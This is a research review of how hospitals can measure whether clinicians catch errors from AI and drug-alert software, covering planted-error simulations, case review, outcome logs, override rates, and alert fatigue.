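The planted errors should include things that the AI fails to mention, because a test with only false alarms would not show whether reviewers miss what the AI misses. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham found that the median share of cancers that readers detected fell by 32 percentage points when AI missed a cancer on a mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked less often at the relevant areas.

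Some tasks have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to test oversight by planting errors in an AI's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a study of one such task, treating critically ill patients. The researchers built a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, tracked clinicians' eye movements and estimated how well they could spot unsafe recommendations. The simulation is more realistic than a written case, but it is a better test of whether clinicians catch plainly dangerous advice than of how well they judge doubtful cases.

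### Review of ordinary cases

A hospital can avoid artificial error rates by having independent doctors review a sample of real cases. They should judge each output before they learn what the treating clinician did, because her decision might influence theirs. They need to review accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, since most missed errors will be among those accepted.

The main difficulty is that errors are scarce. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the reviewers need about

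1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 errors.

If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 96 wrong ones means reviewing about 1,920 ordinary cases. Halving the margin of error from 10 points to 5 would take about four times as many cases. The false override rate is much easier to estimate, because 1,920 cases contain about 1,824 correct outputs.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of about this size at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of the clinicians there were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. They could press a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes, and they were free to ignore them. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them. The clinicians did not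 act on the harmful advice in 48 of these encounters, adopted part of it in 42 and adopted all of it in 25. Their catch rate was 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 51%.

More worryingly, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful outputs but only 22% of beneficial advice. In 362 encounters, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the system had given helpful guidance. Clinicians in control of the system would reject bad advice more often than good advice, but by this count they did the reverse. However, the 78% of beneficial advice they did not use is not quite a false override rate, because it leaves out correct outputs that merely confirmed a good plan.

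The figures may also make the clinicians look worse than they were. The researchers audited the harmful recommendations that reviewers had rated as major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who "adopted" such advice may have kept her own plan. In that case she and the system had made the same error, the situation *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns about, and a right to override could hardly have helped. One reviewer also gave 10 of the 37 major ratings, although all the reviewers had completed a training workshop and a calibration exercise.

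Hospitals can find errors with less physician review by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an automated judge first rates how harmful each AI error could be. The researchers then sample separately from the potentially unsafe errors and the rest, and hide the judge's ratings from the physicians who review them. If the physicians see half of the suspicious cases and one in fifty of the others, each suspicious case they review counts as two and each of the others as fifty, so that the estimate represents all the cases. This method still depends on agreement among human reviewers, and the researchers had ten annotators rate the same 50 errors to measure how far clinicians agree.

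### Logs linked to outcomes

Computer logs cover every case, not a sample. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) say that a hospital should record at least which patients were eligible, whether the system was running, what it showed to whom and when, how the clinician responded, and what happened to the patient within a set time. The hospital also needs data on staffing and how ill patients are, because clinicians may override more often when patients are sicker or the ward is busier. The framework is untested, and two of its authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

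A hospital that judges overrides by patient outcomes can overestimate how often its clinicians were right. Suppose a model recommends biopsies for 100 men and a radiologist rejects 20 of the recommendations. The hospital soon learns which of the 80 men who have a biopsy have cancer, but a cancer among the other 20 may go undetected for years. Until then, all 20 overrides look harmless in the log. The hospital could reduce this bias by asking a second radiologist to read a random sample of the rejected cases, or by following those patients for longer.

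Kirchhoff and colleagues also warn that logs alone cannot establish cause. To get a useful comparison, a hospital can first run the system in the background without showing anyone its outputs, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. The hospital can then compare clinicians' unaided decisions with the system's advice, and later find out how their decisions change once they see that advice.

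Serious outcomes are usually too rare to reveal the effect of overrides. The Kenyan team also ran the randomised trial that Ranji cited, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which enrolled 9,691 patients. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the system's most urgent alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe. With only 42 errors, even a review this large can estimate a catch rate near 50% only to within about 15 percentage points.

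### Checklists and tests

Checking paperwork is much cheaper than any of these methods. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has been trained, and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors and correctly override them.

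| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Whether training, documents and controls exist | How many errors people catch and how many right outputs they discard |
| Main cost | Staff time for an audit | Specialists, clinicians' time and many cases |
| Main weakness | A hospital can pass although its staff catch nothing | Results may not apply to another ward or a new version |

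Existing guidance for hospitals tends to favour measures that an auditor can check off. Dennstädt and colleagues, for example, recommend "explainability dashboards" and structured override protocols. Either might help, but a hospital can adopt both without learning whether its radiologists catch more errors. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* similarly points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint without demonstrating effective oversight.

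Testing everything would be impractical. A clinic that receives 500 outputs a year would take almost four years to collect 1,920 cases, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. The vendor could reasonably run a simulation before selling the system and after major updates, since it can spread the cost over many customers. Hospitals could then pool samples of ordinary cases, but they would still have to check staffing and workload locally, because a catch rate measured in a quiet reading room is a poor guide to the rate in a crowded one.

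### The ethics of planted errors

A simulation with planted errors puts no patient at risk, but it involves some deception. Participants should know they are taking part in a test, yet telling them that some outputs are wrong may make them unusually alert. In a study of fake X-rays, only 41% of radiologists who did not know its purpose spontaneously noticed AI-generated images, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The two figures measure different things, but a hospital that announced its planted errors just before a test would probably overestimate how many its staff catch on a normal day. Instead, it could tell staff when they start the job that occasional training sessions will contain errors, and explain each error immediately afterwards.

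Planting errors in live care is much harder to justify, because it would expose patients to a risk they had not agreed to, without benefiting them. If clinicians caught errors at about the rate seen in the Kenyan clinics, they would miss more than half of the planted ones, so the hospital would need a reliable way to stop each planted error before anyone acted on it. Staff who knew that some outputs were fake might also reject more of the real ones, which would raise the false override rate that the test was supposed to measure.

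As a compromise, a hospital could mix old scans, with false AI outputs attached, into a radiologist's ordinary worklist and remove her reports on them before they reached a patient's record. Real patients would still wait longer. At four minutes a scan, a test with 96 errors among 1,920 scans would take 128 hours of radiologists' work. With errors in 30% of the scans, the test would take only about 21 hours but would be less realistic.

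### Measuring individuals

To calculate a department's catch rate, analysts have to link each output to the clinician's response and a reviewer's verdict. They do not need the clinician's name for this, but someone needs it to retrain her. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend comparing override rates by specialty, ward and seniority "where governance permits". A senior specialist who rejects most alerts may have found a fault in the system, while a junior doctor who accepts most of them may need help. Their minimum record therefore includes an identifier for the user or session. They would limit the risk by restricting access, storing identities separately and deleting records after a set time, but comparing rates this way could still conflict with S. 2997, which would ban sharing override data about identifiable professionals.

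The conflict is smaller than it looks, because routine data are too sparse to show how well one person performs. A doctor who receives 200 outputs a year from a system that is wrong 5% of the time will see about ten errors. If she catches five, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A hospital that disciplined her on that evidence would punish bad luck as often as bad judgement, so it would lose little by keeping routine figures only for groups of doctors.

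Far fewer simulated cases are enough to identify people who need training. A doctor who catches only 2 of 20 planted errors almost certainly has a catch rate below a third on that kind of case. The hospital could give this result to her and a trainer, but not to the manager who decides her pay. Tying pay to the catch rate alone would be a mistake, since she could reach 100% by rejecting every output.

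## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians in most hospitals override most drug alerts. Reviewers who examine the patients' records often judge these overrides appropriate, though much less often for some types of alert than for others. The share judged appropriate is the usual measure, but it is a weaker test of judgement than it looks, because a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it can score well.

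### Override rates since 2003

*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (Weingart and colleagues, 2003) examined 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices. Doctors overrode 91.2% of allergy warnings and 89.4% of warnings about severe drug interactions. Reviewers judged 36.5% of a sample of the alerts inappropriate, and the researchers concluded that the software gave warnings too readily.

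Three years later, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. The main exception was warnings about serious overdoses, of which they overrode only about a quarter. In one study, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Other researchers had proposed that hospitals tolerate an override rate of at most 40%, but had not explained why.

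Later studies are much larger, and most of their override rates are just as high. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), which covers 233,537 alerts in three American states, clinicians accepted only 9.2% of interaction warnings and 23.0% of allergy warnings. They accepted severe interaction warnings slightly more often than the mildest ones (10.4% against 7.1%), but the rate for severe warnings ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the drugs involved.

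Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Clinicians overrode 95.2% of them. Four-fifths were warnings about duplicate drugs, and ordering nine milligrams of warfarin as tablets of different strengths could set off several at once. Among inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Prescribers overrode serious warnings almost as often at the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, dismissing 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021.

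Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in October 2025, concerns warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 such warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken a painkiller of this type before, and 4% when the patient had not.

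Earlier studies found a similar difference. In the sample that Weingart and colleagues reviewed, the odds of an override were nearly 18 times higher for a renewal than for a new prescription. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, her doctor has a good reason to dismiss a warning about them. The reason is weaker if her kidneys have deteriorated during the year, or if the danger is rare and she may have been lucky to avoid it.

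A high override rate is therefore compatible with all four views of the right to override. Nurses' unions could take a 95% rate as evidence of poor software, while the hospitals that opposed AB 2575 could take it as evidence that clinicians discard good advice. Someone has to examine the patients' records to find out which is true.

### Twenty-three studies compared

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gathered 23 studies of overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Poly and colleagues also give ranges for five types of alert:

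| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

The table shows roughly how widely results differ, but some of the figures behind it are wrong or inconsistent. For the 2003 study, Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of overrides as appropriate, but that is the share of alerts the reviewers considered valid. Van der Sijs reports that the reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' overrides of valid alerts. A warning can be correct and still not be a good reason to change the prescription.

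Other figures have similar problems. The overall range for appropriate overrides starts at 29.4%, even though the range for interaction alerts starts at 0%. That 0% comes from a study whose reviewers examined only 15 interaction overrides. The range for kidney alerts starts at 27%, even though Poly and colleagues list a study with a rate of 12%. The ranges are reliable evidence that rates vary widely, but the original papers are a better source for any single number.

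### One hospital, two systems

An override rate can change because the software changes. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had spent years refining its own prescribing software, and replaced it with a commercial system in May 2015. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared three months under each system. Overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, although staff ordered fewer drugs in the later period. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

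Part of the increase came from warnings about minor interactions, many of which the old system had filtered out. But clinicians also overrode a larger share of warnings about the same drugs. Haloperidol, which doctors give to agitated patients, can disturb the heart's rhythm when combined with certain other drugs. Clinicians overrode 73.2% of warnings about such combinations under the old system and 96.2% under the new one. The new system also waited until doctors signed their orders to show warnings, and let them override several at once.

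This comparison supports the view that an override right works only under certain conditions. The hospital's clinicians could override interaction warnings under both systems, but they accepted about a quarter of the warnings under one and almost none under the other.

### How reviewers judge an override

Most research teams judge overrides in a similar way. A group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and earlier studies. The group tests the criteria on a sample of cases and revises them until its members agree. A reviewer then checks each patient's record for facts that justify the override. Another reviewer independently judges some or all of the same cases, and a third usually settles any disagreement.

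*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) used this method for warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Suppose a doctor renews a patient's prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, although the patient's latest test puts his kidney function below the limit for it. The reviewer looks at the patient's results over the past six months to see whether his kidneys are steadily getting worse. She then looks for evidence behind the doctor's stated reason, such as notes that the patient has tolerated the drug, and checks how the doctor monitored him and whether he had already tried a substitute. If his kidney function had only dipped briefly below the limit, she would probably judge the override appropriate.

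Reviewers who follow such criteria usually agree. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But reviewers who apply the same overly strict rule will also agree. Reviewers also depend on the record, so they may fault a doctor who had a good reason but didn't write it down.

A bigger limitation is that reviewers judge the decision, not the thinking behind it. In the warfarin example, a reviewer who thought the record justified giving both drugs would approve of the careful doctor's override and the hurried doctor's.

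### Results from Boston

Much of the best evidence comes from one hospital network in Boston, Partners HealthCare, and from overlapping teams of researchers. In one of their studies, clinicians treating outpatients between 2009 and 2011 overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate, but the figure was 92% for allergy warnings and 12% for advice about kidney function.

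In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018) found even larger differences between types of alert among hospital patients. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The reviewers agreed with 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug warnings and 96.5% for allergy warnings. They agreed with only 26.4% of overrides when the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and with 2.2% when it did so because of poor kidney function.

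The results for allergies support the nurses' unions. Many allergy warnings come from inaccurate records. For example, if a patient reacts to a tablet that combines paracetamol with an opioid, her record may list an allergy to the combination, and the software will then show a warning whenever a doctor orders paracetamol alone. Clinicians who had to obey such warnings would withhold drugs that are safe for the patient. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 allergy warnings in the same network and found that reviewers approved of over 96% of the overrides.

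The kidney results support the hospital coalition, since clinicians rejected advice that reviewers thought they should have taken. Cho and colleagues looked more closely at such alerts in the network's primary care practices, where prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. They approved of fewer than 5% of the overrides for new prescriptions, compared with about 36% for renewals. Prescribers most often explained an override by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, but reviewers accepted fewer than a third of those overrides.

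*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), the best-known of the Boston studies, examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 36 primary care practices over three years. The network had already removed many unimportant warnings, so the remaining ones should have deserved attention, but prescribers overrode 60.2% of them. Reviewers judged 338 of a sample of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate.

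The 158 inappropriate overrides included 45 that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, for instance when a man took sildenafil (Viagra) with a prostate drug. Another 34 risked serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels. Slight and colleagues concluded that prescribers override warnings of serious injury even when the software gives relatively few false ones, which strongly supports the hospital coalition's position.

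The 68.2% is based on eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, excluding anyone who had received fewer than 20 alerts, so it does not describe the network's prescribers in general. These prescribers may have judged alerts less well than their colleagues. But when Cho and colleagues compared the most frequent overriders with other prescribers on kidney alerts, they found little difference. Reviewers approved of 28.4% of overrides by the most frequent overriders and 31.6% of those by other prescribers. Override rate was therefore a poor guide to judgement, which is a reason for hospitals not to rank staff by it.

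The screening in the study by Slight and colleagues was also fairly crude. An expert panel rejected many overrides because of the risks of the drug pair, whatever the patient's history. It could reject an override even if the patient had taken sildenafil with his prostate drug for years without feeling faint.

Reviewers in Riyadh approved of 79.5% of 307 overrides, but of only 62% of overrides of allergy warnings and 43% of overrides of warnings about newly recorded allergies. These results may differ from Boston's because clinicians in Riyadh took more risks, the records were more accurate, or the reviewers were stricter. A hospital therefore can't assume that its clinicians are right to dismiss allergy warnings just because clinicians elsewhere were.

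The overall figure for Riyadh also depends on the sampling. Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed a similar number of cases for most types of alert, although duplicate-drug warnings were far more common than the rest. If each type were weighted by how often clinicians overrode it, the share of appropriate overrides would be about 87%.

### Whether "will monitor" means monitoring

Prescribers in Slight and colleagues' study had to choose a reason before overriding a drug interaction warning. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 overrides. This can be a good reason, since many risky drug combinations can be used safely if someone orders the right blood test in time.

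The researchers checked whether prescribers had ordered the tests. They allowed three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need, two weeks for a test of digoxin (a heart drug), and three days for methotrexate, which can damage the bone marrow. Of the 121 overrides with this reason that passed the first screening, prescribers had followed up on only 43 (35.5%).

Prescribers followed through more often when they gave other reasons. Of the 35 decisions that passed the screening with the reason "will adjust dose as recommended", 21 led to the right adjustment or monitoring. In 63 of the 78 cases where the prescriber wrote that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the patient had taken the newer drug long enough for the claim to be plausible. Overall, prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases that reviewers had called appropriate. If an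 override counted as appropriate only when the prescriber also carried out the intended action, the rate of appropriate overrides would fall from 68.2% to 43%.

Prescribers elsewhere gave even less informative reasons. In Riyadh, clinicians selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only repeats that they overrode the alert. About two-thirds of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007), a study at six US veterans' medical centres, similarly found that the reasons were rarely useful to the pharmacists who checked the prescriptions.

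This is some of the strongest evidence for the view that the right to override is nominal and shifts blame. According to the record, the doctor considered the warning and chose a safe way to proceed, but in most cases nobody ordered the test. The record may also harm her if the patient bleeds, because it shows that the software warned her and that she promised to monitor him.

### Harm after an override

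Patients are seldom harmed after a single override. In three early studies that van der Sijs describes, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Reviewers in two of these studies judged that preventable adverse events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

These rates mean little without a comparison to alerts that doctors heeded. Weingart and colleagues found three adverse drug events among 122 overridden alerts and none among 67 heeded ones. At the same rate, fewer than two events would be expected among the 67, so finding none could easily be chance. The study was too small to tell whether overriding caused any harm.

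A larger study in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, between July 2016 and April 2017, compared appropriate with inappropriate overrides. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of alerts they considered clinically important, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, then looked for adverse drug events, but could do so only for the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug.

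The reviewers found 56 definite or possible adverse events. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds remained about six times higher for inappropriate overrides after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. This supports the hospital coalition's concern by linking poor overrides to patients' injuries, and it suggests that the reviewers' criteria identified real danger.

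But the link between inappropriate overrides and adverse events may be weaker than it looks. Most of the serious events were abnormal readings of the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. Many drugs lengthen this interval, and a very long one can lead to cardiac arrest. When the pharmacists judged whether an override was appropriate, they considered the patient's QT interval from before treatment. The researchers then counted an interval above 500 milliseconds after treatment as an adverse event. A patient who already had a long interval was therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to have an adverse event recorded, even if the new drug had no effect on her heart.

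Clinicians in the study overrode a warning about giving the antidepressant trazodone with an HIV drug to a patient whose interval was 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient's heart later stopped, and the patient died a few days afterwards. The reviewers classed the drugs as a possible cause.

The published rates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because these were much more common. Preventing every inappropriate override would therefore not have prevented most of the events. A patient in intensive care may need a risky drug, and it can cause harm even when giving it was the right decision.

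Other evidence suggests that few overrides need correcting. At the hospital with 38,409 very severe interaction alerts, pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations. Wong and colleagues found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of warnings against "contraindicated" combinations, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

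### The perfect reader and the random clicker

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid, meaning the doctor should change the order, and 900 are irrelevant. One doctor reads every alert and overrides only the 900 irrelevant ones. Another overrides 900 at random without reading any.

| | Perfect reader | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 900 | 810 |
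| Valid alerts overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate overrides | 100% | 90% |
| Valid alerts heeded | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Both doctors override 90% of alerts. The random clicker's overrides are appropriate 90% of the time, which is better than in most of the published studies, but he also ignores 90% of valid warnings. His false override rate is therefore 90%, compared with zero for the perfect reader.

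If *v* is the share of alerts that are valid and a clinician overrides alerts at random, a share 1 − *v* of his overrides will be appropriate on average, however many he makes. Because this share depends only on the software, improving the alerts could make him appear worse even if he behaves exactly as before. Suppose a hospital has 100 valid alerts and 900 irrelevant ones, and removes 800 of the irrelevant ones. The share of his overrides that are appropriate will fall from about 90% to about 50%.

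The reverse seems to have happened in intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Reviewers judged 27% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate under the old software and 87.5% under the commercial system that replaced it. The rate rose mainly because the new system gave worse warnings, flagging many routine doses of potassium and magnesium.

In the same units, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, which suggests that they found the alerts useful. But reviewers judged only 3 of the 21 overrides they sampled to be appropriate. If most warnings of some type are valid and clinicians accept nearly all of them, their few overrides may well be mistakes. A low share of appropriate overrides would then be a poor reason to restrict the right to override.

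Real clinicians sometimes do even worse than the random clicker. At one hospital, they overrode all 42,195 kidney alerts in a year. Reviewers found that only 12.5% of the alerts that recommended a different dose had appeared for a good reason, and they judged 90.5% of the overrides of those alerts appropriate. That high rate does not show good judgement, because the clinicians overrode every alert, including the valid ones.

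### How many valid alerts clinicians heed

To tell the two doctors apart, reviewers have to start with the alerts rather than the overrides and count how many valid alerts clinicians followed. Few research teams have done this.

One early study in van der Sijs's review covered warnings about incorrect doses for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all the warnings but only 48% of the valid ones. Since 39% of the warnings were false, doctors must have overridden nearly all of the false ones. If the reviewers classified the warnings correctly, the doctors could clearly tell valid warnings from false ones. By the usual measure they would still have looked worse than the random clicker, because only about 57% of the warnings they overrode were false.

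*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text beside the order, and the doctor could carry on without responding. Reviewers considered only 28 of the alerts to be clinically relevant. Doctors heeded 13 of these and overrode 15. They also overrode 340 irrelevant alerts, and the reviewers agreed with all 340 overrides.

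The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, although the doctors had missed more than half of the relevant alerts. The doctors still did better than chance. They heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, while someone overriding at random at the same 92.9% rate would have heeded about 2. The usual measure, the share of overrides that were appropriate, hardly reflects this difference, because it was about 96% for the doctors and would have been about 93% for random overrides.

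According to the hospital's computer log, doctors changed their orders after 182 of the 382 alerts. But when the reviewers read the records, they found that in most of these cases doctors had prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours, and they counted those cases as overrides. If the hospital had relied on the log alone, it would have greatly overestimated how often its doctors followed the software.

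Park and colleagues' results need some caution. They chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so the true share of relevant alerts that doctors heed could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about whether a doctor's response was appropriate (kappa 0.28), and settled their differences by discussion.

Even so, the Seoul study weakens the claim that human oversight is purely symbolic, since doctors used their freedom to override alerts far better than chance. The hospital coalition can also point to 15 relevant warnings that doctors should have heeded. But if the hospital had made every alert binding, it would have corrected those 15 decisions and changed 340 others that the reviewers thought were right.

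## Whether repetition and workload stop clinicians from weighing alerts

The emergency doctors in Seoul overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that reviewers considered relevant, and the records don't show whether the doctors read those alerts first. A doctor who reads a warning and misjudges it is still exercising judgement, and training might improve that judgement. If she closes the alert without reading it, she has the same right to override but isn't overseeing anything. Researchers offer three explanations for high override rates, and each suggests a different remedy.

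### Habituation, overload and reasoned response

A doctor who closes the warning about warfarin and the antibiotic may have seen it so often that she hardly notices it any more, which is habituation. Or she may have noticed it but had no attention to spare, because three other windows had opened and a nurse was asking her a question, which is overload. Both count as alert fatigue, a term that *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces to "alarm fatigue" in aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. But closing the warning may also be a reasoned response rather than fatigue, if she already checks clotting in all her patients on warfarin and knows that the warning is only ever a reminder to do so.

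The explanations make different predictions:

| | New alerts | Busy periods | More accurate alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Clinicians respond well at first, then less with each exposure | Little change, except that exposures accumulate faster | Little improvement if the alerts look the same as before |
| Overload | A new alert does no better than an old one shown at the same moment | Clinicians respond less, then recover when work eases | Improvement only if fewer alerts compete for attention |
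| Reasoned response | The response depends on how relevant the alert is | Little change, unless the patients are different | Clinicians heed more alerts once they notice the difference |

A reasoned response can also turn into a habit. In her first month, a doctor may correctly conclude that a warning is almost always irrelevant and start closing it on sight. If the hospital fixes the rule that triggers it a year later, she may keep closing the warning even though it is now usually valid. The most informative test is therefore to make alerts more accurate and see whether clinicians start heeding them.

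Bedside monitor alarms pose a related problem, but evidence about them may not apply to alerts from prescribing software. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, treat alarms and alerts separately because they come from different sources and require different actions.

### A comparison of 112 clinicians

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians disregard alerts because they have become used to them or because they are overloaded. They used records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests,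 and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, a rate that could hardly fall further, so most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

The researchers measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits each clinician had in a year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many kinds of illness the patients had. They could not review a million alerts by hand to see which were useful, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings.

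| Measure | Reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median | Effect after adjustment for the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% and 20.6% | No clear effect |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% and 26.7% | 30% lower acceptance for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% and 25.4% | 10% lower acceptance for each extra five percentage points |
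| Kinds of illness per patient | 18.9% and 23.5% | About half the acceptance for each extra kind, but possibly chance |

These are relative changes. If a clinician who receives three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, the model predicts that a similar clinician who receives four will accept about 14%.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results fit overload rather than habituation. But they compared clinicians with one another, so a low acceptance rate may cause extra reminders as well as result from them. Suppose a flu vaccine reminder returns at every visit until someone acts on it. A doctor who orders the vaccine at the first visit sees one reminder and accepts it. A colleague who ignores it at three visits sees three reminders and accepts none, so her own decisions have raised both the number of reminders she gets and the share that are repeats.

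Clinicians were also more likely to override an alert if they had overridden it the first time. They overrode 87.9% of a reminder's later appearances for the same patient if they had overridden the first, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Habit could explain this pattern, but so could a good reason for overriding that still applied at the next visit.

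Clinicians accepted 91% more reminders for each extra drug warning they received per visit, which fits poorly with the overload explanation. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explains this result. Such differences could also explain the results that do fit overload.

### Busy years and busy hours

The finding about visits per year is weak evidence about busy periods, because that measure mainly separates clinicians who worked a lot at these centres from those who worked there less. A part-time doctor who sees 800 patients a year in overcrowded afternoons may be more rushed than a colleague who sees 2,000 at a steady pace. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

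*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in another hospital's emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. This is indirect evidence against workload as the explanation, because pressure of work might be expected to cause more overrides when patients are sickest. It suggests that doctors take more care when more is at stake, although the sickest patients may also have set off more relevant alerts.

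*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* compared ward rounds with other times at an English hospital. During rounds, doctors were less likely to act on prompts to assess a patient's risk of blood clots, but just as likely to act on prompts to review antibiotics. In interviews, they explained that they reviewed drugs on the round and left clot assessments for the afternoon. A general shortage of attention would have affected both prompts, so they seem to have dismissed the clot prompt because it came at the wrong time of day. That is a reasoned response as long as they remember the assessment later.

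### What happens to a new alert

During the study, the New York centres introduced six reminders that the researchers could follow for at least six months. If clinicians had become habituated to these reminders, acceptance would have started high and then fallen. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed that pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

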